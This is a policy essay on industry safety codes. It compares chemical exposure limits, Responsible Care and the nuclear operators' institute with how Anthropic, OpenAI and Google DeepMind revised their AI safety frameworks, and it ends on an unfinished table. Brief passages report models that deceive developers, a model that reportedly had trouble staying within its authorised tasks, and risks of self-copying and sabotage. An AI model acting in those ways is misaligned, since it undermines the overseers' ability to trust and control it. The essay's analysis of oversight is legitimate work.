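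New decisions seemed to be getting stricter. Rappaport (1993), in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility*, studied 27 substances whose limits the committee intended to change. The median reduction was 7.5-fold in 1989–1991, compared with 2- to 2.5-fold in earlier decades. The stricter approach seemed to apply only to carcinogens. It would also take a long time to reach the rest of the list, where the median age of the limits was 16.5 years.

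### How feasibility turns into safety

A limit can end up close to current practice even when everyone acts in good faith. A committee that wants human evidence has to study people who have already been exposed to the chemical, often at concentrations convenient for manufacturers. If no factory keeps exposure to a tenth of that level, nobody can observe whether its workers would be healthier. The committee may also mistake a company doctor's report that nobody has complained for evidence that the usual level is safe.

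The committee may also hesitate to recommend a limit that most factories would fail to meet. In 1968 Stokinger praised industrial experience as a source of "realistic" limits that did not need large safety factors. He thought such factors led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". Engineering costs are relevant to what a government should require, but they do not affect how much of a chemical a person can safely breathe.

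The last step is to publish the resulting number as a health limit. Employers can then treat meeting it as proof that they have done enough, and companies facing lawsuits can argue that they had no reason to expect harm below it. Governments may turn it into law. When OSHA based its 1989 rule on TLVs, NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health, presented data indicating that the TLVs for 98 substances were not protective enough. Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport found in *Implications of OSHA's reliance on TLVs in developing the air contaminants standard* (1991) that some of the resulting legal limits were up to 1,000 times higher than those NIOSH recommended.

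### Stating the safe level and the achievable level separately

A safe level is the exposure at which the evidence indicates no harm, or no more than a stated risk. An achievable level is the lowest exposure firms can reach with technology that is available and affordable. A code should ideally give both numbers, and if it gives only one, it should specify which. For lead in 1957, the committee could have kept 0.15 as its estimate of the safe level and listed 0.20 as the level many plants could achieve. Workers would then have known that they might need respirators or shorter shifts until exposures fell to the safe level, and employers would have had a target to work toward.

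In a 2002 statement reproduced in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, ACGIH says that its TLVs rest solely on health factors and that regulators should consider feasibility themselves. Rappaport found that OSHA had assessed both risk and feasibility for the 12 limits it developed on its own. By contrast, NIOSH once recommended the "lowest feasible concentration" for most carcinogens instead of a number, according to its *New Policy*. That label made clear that the recommendation depended on feasibility, but it did not tell workers how much risk remained.

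Separating the two levels still requires judgement. Some carcinogens may have no completely safe dose, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Castleman and Ziem argued in 1988 that this decision is partly political and that representatives of the exposed workers should help make it. The achievable level is also open to dispute, because the firms that would pay to lower exposure know most about what it would cost.

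The same distinction applies to how AI companies protect model weights from theft. A company setting a safe level would start with the harm a stolen model could do, work out which thieves could use it to cause that harm, and require security that would stop them. A company setting an achievable level would start with the security it could have in place by the planned release date. A promise to follow "industry best practice" sets only an achievable level, since every company in the industry might be vulnerable to the same thief.

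Anthropic's policy of October 2024 came closer to stating a safe level. Its stricter security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic justified this exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm. This is an argument about safety, and tests could prove it wrong. However, the standard might also have left out the attackers that Anthropic's defences could not stop, and outsiders could not rule this out without knowing which attackers those were. Anthropic has since moved stricter security into its recommendations for the whole industry, which at least separates what it considers necessary from what it promises to do alone.

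Outsiders would also find it harder to test an AI company's security claims the way Roach and Rappaport tested TLVs. Roach and Rappaport could count sick workers in published studies, whereas a company may never discover that someone has copied its model weights.

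## Free-riding: why some industries keep their codes and others do not

Following a safety code costs a firm money, while much of the benefit, such as public trust in the industry, goes to every firm whether or not it complies. A firm that enjoys this benefit without bearing the cost is free-riding. The US chemical and nuclear industries each set up safety codes after a disaster, but they dealt with free-riding very differently.

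### When following a code pays

A firm that cares only about its own finances will follow a code when

c ≤ pS + sL

Here c is the firm's cost of complying, net of any savings. p is the chance that someone catches a breach, and S is the sanction for it. L is the expected loss to the whole industry that the firm's compliance avoids, and s is the share of that loss the firm would bear.

Suppose c is 10, L is 40 and s is 0.1, with money in millions of dollars a year. The industry as a whole gains from compliance, because spending 10 avoids a loss of 40. But the firm would bear only 4 of that loss, so it breaks the code unless pS reaches 6. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the sanction has to be at least 24.

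A dominant firm might comply without any threat. If s were 0.25, the firm would bear 10 of the loss, enough to justify the cost of complying. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, use this reasoning to explain why a company like DuPont would support a code even if smaller firms free-rode on it.

In the original example, the other firms would bear the remaining 36, so they have a strong reason to punish the firm that breaks the code. But policing costs money, and each firm would rather its rivals paid for it. A trade association can split the cost among its members, but they can resign, so expulsion can't hurt a firm by more than its membership is worth. If membership is worth 5 a year and expulsion is the only penalty, the association cannot raise pS to 6 even if it catches every breach.

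The condition leaves out harm to people outside the industry, unless courts, regulators or customers make firms pay for it. It also assumes that managers act only on calculated self-interest. King and Lenox describe other ways a code might work without formal penalties. Firms could embarrass those that lag behind, managers could adopt new values, and companies could learn from one another how to improve more cheaply. The chemical industry's code relied heavily on these informal influences.

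### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Public opinion of the US chemical industry was already falling, and the share of people with a favourable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

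The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required firms to manage these matters but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but King and Lenox point out that a firm could do this by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

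Chemical firms had a shared loss to avoid. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the programme began.

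This apparent success for the industry may have weakened the incentive to comply. Barnett and King suggest that members reassured people by opening their plants to visitors and responding to accidents together. If an accident no longer hurts other firms, L is smaller, and a firm has less reason to spend money on prevention. The programme also protected non-members' share prices as much as members', so firms could get this benefit without joining.

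### The effect on pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using the emissions that plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit. They scored each firm by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level, then compared how members' and non-members' scores changed each year.

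Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their line of business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but this method relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The result is therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed improvement, and better evidence that it did not speed improvement up. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the decade, so a chemical company could truthfully advertise large reductions even if Responsible Care had not caused them.

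The types of firm that join could still distort this comparison. Firms that found pollution hard to reduce might have joined to get help or improve their image, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods predicted a plant's membership from conditions at the same company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join but should not directly change pollution from its Louisiana plant. This reasoning fails if the company develops cleaner technology for one plant and installs it at the other, although their statistical checks did not show a problem.

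In their main estimate, membership had no statistically significant effect on toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any benefit was probably small. In several other versions of the analysis, members' plants polluted 7–9% more than comparable plants owned by non-members, a gap larger than the average plant's yearly improvement of about 6%. Neither research team could measure plants' output directly, but they used different methods and neither found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

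### The effect on accidents

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66.

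The larger estimate, 2.99, needs some caution. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The estimate depends on the model's prediction that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate among non-members. It was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually use, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The matched estimate is easier to believe, although matching can adjust only for measured differences.

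It would make sense if the code reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents reduces a company's liability and insurance costs, and that closer attention from managers can do a lot to prevent them. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the pollutants. The c in the condition above is therefore much lower for preventing accidents than for reducing pollution. A code without sanctions may help firms take measures that almost pay for themselves, but it is less likely to make them accept a large cost for other people's benefit.

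### Adding deadlines and certification

The association gradually became stricter. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, it gave members until the end of 1999 to implement all the practices. It began naming firms that were behind to a board committee, and in 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and send the ranking to all of them. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, which illustrates the limit on what a voluntary association can demand.

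From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

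Outside checks could still be useful despite these results. The association's earlier, optional verification looked at whether a company had a system for meeting the codes, but not how well the system worked. If the compulsory version had the same weakness, it would have helped catch missing paperwork but revealed little about pollution. Certification also raises only p, the chance of being caught. If a firm that fails faces no serious penalty, the expected penalty, pS, stays low however often the certifier visits.

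### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its founding chairman told Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study Barnett and King quote, that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly concluded that nuclear operators had acted out of self-interest, because an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival depend on its worst performers.

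The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote the section on its own work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects US reactors. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum, and score it from 1 to 5. They then present the results to the company's chief executive.

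Chief executives also have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. The evaluations are confidential, so the public cannot use them to pressure a poorly run plant, and INPO relies on executives not wanting to look bad in front of people who understand what the score means.

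If a company does not respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. This threat carries more weight than expulsion from the chemical association did, because INPO is connected to bodies that an operator cannot avoid:

- **The regulator.** If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure that someone reports this to the NRC. King and Lenox say that INPO twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.
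- **The insurer.** INPO sends its evaluation reports to the industry's mutual insurer, which looks for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site.

Federal law also makes companies share the cost of a major accident. If damage to the public exceeds the $500 million of private liability insurance that a large reactor must carry, the owners of all participating reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Its own safety spending does little to reduce this risk, so it has good reason to support an institute that can put pressure on the other companies.

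Nuclear operators also found it easier to pay for safety. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition because of regulation. Many operators could recover their costs through regulator-approved electricity prices, so compliance cost shareholders less. This advantage has weakened now that some utilities compete with one another.

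### How good the evidence for INPO is

Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO reports fewer unplanned shutdowns, more reliable safety systems and fewer plants with low scores. These signs are encouraging, but the scores are INPO's own and there is no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a programme's effect is hard to identify when almost every firm in an industry joins at the same time.

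INPO was also not the only influence on safety. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to INPO, a strong regulator and the companies' own safety culture, among other causes. The industry's record cannot show how much safer INPO made its members.

Peer pressure alone clearly did not solve the problem of long working hours at nuclear plants. Twenty years after INPO's founding, plants were still making frequent exceptions to the limits meant to prevent fatigue. About a quarter of the sites that gave the NRC data for 1999 reported more than 2,000 exceptions each during planned shutdowns and other outages. The NRC later introduced enforceable limits, and sites averaged 38 waivers for the whole of 2010, though the two figures may not be fully comparable because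 the rules had changed.

The evidence for INPO is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution. The main argument for copying INPO is that its incentives made breaking the code expensive.

### Which industry AI resembles

Like nuclear operators, the companies developing the most capable AI models are few, and the harms they are trying to prevent could frighten the public as much as a reactor accident. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and US law does not require a licence to train or release a model. They have also mostly judged their own compliance. Apart from recent laws in the EU and California, the sanctions they face are closer to those of Responsible Care in the 1990s than to those nuclear operators faced.

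An accident at one AI company could seriously harm the others. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, governments might restrict similar models from every company. Car recalls can also hurt rivals. Barnett and King cite earlier research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

On the other hand, Nash found that firms were more likely to share a reputation when they sold commodities to other businesses, as chemical companies do. AI companies sell to the public under well-known names, so customers might respond to a smaller failure by switching to a rival. Researchers could test this by tracking the share prices of listed AI companies after incidents at their competitors.

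L is an expected loss, so it also depends on what companies believe. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will give it little weight when deciding whether to delay a release. Bhopal and Three Mile Island changed the minds of chemical and nuclear executives, but AI has not had a comparable disaster.

Competition also raises the cost of compliance. Suppose the firm in the original example learns that waiting for a safeguard would lose it some customers to a rival, which raises c from 10 to 30. Then pS has to reach 26 instead of 6. A code can therefore stop working even if its text and penalties stay the same. Some AI companies have added competitor clauses, which let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals do.

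### Could insurance supply the sanction?

An insurer could charge a careless AI company more or refuse to cover it. In the original example, an extra premium of 12 would be enough to make the firm comply if the insurer noticed half of all breaches. This would work only if the company needed insurance, which may require a law, and if the insurer could see the company's test results and security arrangements.

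The insurer would also have to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because a company gains nothing from following a code if its insurer treats it the same as everyone else. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover any business associated with chemicals, even where its operations posed no danger to the public, according to a trade press report that Barnett and King quote. AI insurers could easily make the same mistake of treating all companies alike, because they have no history of catastrophic losses to set prices from. Nuclear insurers can use INPO's evaluations, but someone would need to produce an equivalent for AI insurers.

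Insurance is also less useful for the worst harms. The nuclear industry's combined liability cover stops at about $16.3 billion per accident, after which Congress decides whether to provide more help. An insurer has no financial reason to demand precautions against losses it will never pay. Insurance could encourage AI companies to prevent moderate harms, but a regulator would still need to deal with catastrophes.

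### Agreements to hold back

If AI companies agreed to wait for the same safeguards before releasing new models, none would lose customers to a less careful rival by waiting. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly restricting what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models might be such a restriction. King and Lenox say that US antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on firms that break a collective agreement. According to Scientific American's *Safety First*, the Deepwater Horizon commission noted that an oil industry version of INPO might need an exemption from these rules.

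Sharing information about accidents or developing a common test carries less legal risk for companies than agreeing on a joint release date. INPO's members exchange details of equipment failures but not power market data, and INPO expects them not to use what they learn for competitive advantage. AI companies could adopt similar restrictions.

A company can promise to pause without an agreement with its rivals, but it then bears all the losses while they continue. A government could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same safeguards from every company. It could also give companies a limited antitrust exemption to agree on safeguards, but they might use it to delay products for commercial reasons or to make it harder for new competitors to enter. A regulator would therefore need to approve the specific terms and be able to withdraw its approval.

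## How AI companies have revised their own safety frameworks

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment to pause that did not depend on any agreement with its rivals. Anthropic publishes the old versions of its safety framework and a log of changes, so outsiders can follow this commitment and other clauses through all nine versions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made some similar changes to their frameworks.

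### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic would have to move a sufficiently dangerous model from ASL-2 safeguards to the stricter ASL-3. It later explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be able to do.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, covered a new hazard but loosened the rules on testing. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists a new threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Under version 2.0 it led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first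 had in mind did not justify ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework set numbers for its tests, including a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 replaced these with general requirements and informal estimates. Anthropic argued that specific methods went out of date and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic had just found that it was not fully following these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, and a rule that nobody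 knows how to follow offers little protection. But when a company relaxes a rule after breaking it, outsiders lose the standard they could have used to judge its next round of tests.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary from 2024, describes another change. Version 1.0 of the policy aimed at "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, while version 2.0 covered only security against theft. The commentary acknowledges that version 1.0 did not really apply the broader aim at ASL-3.

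In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In version 2.2, released in May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The company argued that a large-scale biological threat was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's filters than from an employee stealing the model. As with the earlier exclusion of some state attackers, outsiders could not rule out that Anthropic had fitted the standard to its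 defences, especially since it made the change in the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It has published marked-up comparisons for the four later updates but not for this much larger one. The main clauses changed as follows.

| Clause | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
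|---|---|---|
| Pause | A promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready | Delays only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals | Strong safeguards, with an option to weaken them because of rivals | More modest safeguards, with a duty to strengthen them in certain situations |
| Security | ASL-3, with a stricter ASL-4 standard for more dangerous models | ASL-3, with protection against state attackers as a recommendation to the industry |
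| AI research | From 2.1, one threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | A single threshold, based mainly on a doubling of the pace of progress |
| Outside review | From 2.0, some input from outside experts | Full review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. If a model could help create a new kind of weapon, Anthropic promises similar protections over a wider range of uses, but recommends that the industry protect such models even against well-resourced attackers. This would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from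 the research institute RAND that should stop state-level attackers from stealing a model.

Anthropic's changes weakened its promises about future models, which are likely to be more dangerous. As Williams and Freund note, the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The revised framework added a threshold for models that could sabotage important work, but removed nuclear and radiological risks without explanation.

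### What the competitor clauses allow

According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in response to competitors only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a single other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to urge the US government to act.

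In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced this exception with commitments to strengthen its safeguards in certain situations. As of version 3.4, there are three:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
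- **All relevant rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models if necessary.
- **A rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model.

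None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest then, and the policy describes something like this situation as likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its managers. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies. Rivals rarely reveal what their unreleased models can do, so the duties to delay might never take effect.

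### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic's main reason for revising its framework was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. A company that falls behind may also lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. Anthropic had hoped for government help by the time models became this dangerous, but it found that governments had moved slowly and that US politics had turned toward competitiveness. It also quoted RAND's view that the highest security level, Level 5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

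Another reason was that the thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also came to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future levels were too rigid.

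Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Making the consequences less severe should make it easier for the company to be honest, but it also means that an admission leads to less action.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. But he said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if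 other developers did not make similar ones.

Karnofsky's defence fits version 2.0 better than version 1.0, whose exception covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic was always free to change its policy, since it was voluntary, but that does not make the original promise meaningless. People may have joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulation partly because they believed it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also acknowledges that the situation Anthropic feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, had not yet arisen when it withdrew the commitment.

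Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, then became more positive. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They considered three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception, or dropping the promise openly. They preferred the last because it was honest and came with new forms of disclosure.

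Williams and Freund's preference for honesty is reasonable. Anthropic says it could have kept its promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which outsiders would have found harder to detect. But openness does not restore the protection the promise offered. They also argued that if Anthropic really believed the problem was collective, it should push harder for regulation and make more commitments within its own control, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

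### What Anthropic added

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and some that it uses only internally, assess the overall level of risk, and explain why the company decided to continue. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by citing the risks other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

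The reports make specific claims that critics can dispute. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to argue that its models' hidden goals or tendencies would not lead to catastrophe, then lists limitations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already disputed part of the February report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to reflect changes discussed during the review.

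Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for readers to properly judge its conclusions. In April 2026, it let the trust request other reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction. But it also stopped requiring that all regular staff receive the unredacted reports and now promises them to at least 200 employees, which leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share across a growing company.

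The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments", but that it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. One goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The target was demanding and the result measurable, although Anthropic made the comparison itself. An earlier goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects, and launching them is little evidence that they will succeed.

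### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI research more often than any other main clause of its safety framework. The threshold matters because AI that speeds up its own development could create other dangers faster than people can prepare for them. In version 2.1 of the framework, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

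On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the threshold, which Anthropic's next model might well have crossed. The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic did not simply abandon the analysis, since it was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models.

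Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's scale by nine. At double the pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, with the same effect as multiplying scale by 81.

Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI tools speed up research but overall progress does not accelerate. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without the tools, but stays at a factor of nine with them. The tools have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, yet the threshold is not met because progress has not accelerated. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. However, AI could be doing much of the company's research before this threshold applied. The AI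 writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, that simple threshold definitions had given way to more detailed ones.

Anthropic declared the threshold met despite the narrower definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus from 10 November 2026, shortly before the company's stock market debut. In it, Anthropic said it based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

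This is some evidence that companies will be more candid if they lose less by it. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks, so the policy may not be the only cause. The consequences were also milder than a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development closely, test its models' behaviour and publish the results, but it doesn't have to pause unless one of the situations involving rivals applies.

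### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework's four risk levels with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It also began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category, which made the framework stricter in that respect, but stopped tracking persuasion.

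OpenAI's 2025 revision also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to use quietly than an unconditional exception, but they do not set a fixed minimum. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be more protective.

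Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The revision made the framework more specific by recommending a security level for each capability threshold, and it added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. But the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

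Anthropic was therefore not the first of the three to present some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. But it had widened its competitor exception in October 2024, before either of the other companies made its promises depend on what rivals did. This order fits Williams and Freund's concern that companies copy one another's exceptions, but the companies may have reached the same conclusion independently because they faced the same competition.

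### When safety concerns delayed a model

Companies have sometimes accepted delays for safety. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

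This is stronger evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. The sacrifice was limited, however, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision also concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, so it shows that OpenAI would act on its own safety standards, but not that it would stop at a threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

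On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

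Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

Anthropic said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and nothing in its published commitments clearly required it. The company also began waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to research its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes these as voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as the latest. Its practice is therefore stricter than its code in these respects for now, but it could return to its earlier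 practice without changing the code.

The delay also weakens the argument for dropping the pause commitment entirely. An open-ended pause might still leave Anthropic far behind, but the company evidently thought a delay of at least six weeks was acceptable. It could have replaced the old commitment with one to wait for a fixed period when safeguards were not ready. In his essay, Amodei does answer Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation by asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how quickly companies use AI to improve AI.

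### Stricter, weaker and clearer clauses

The following table sorts the main changes in Anthropic's policy by the four measures of drift. The numbers refer to versions.

| Measure | Stricter | Weaker | Merely clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm compared with non-members | No data | No data | No data |
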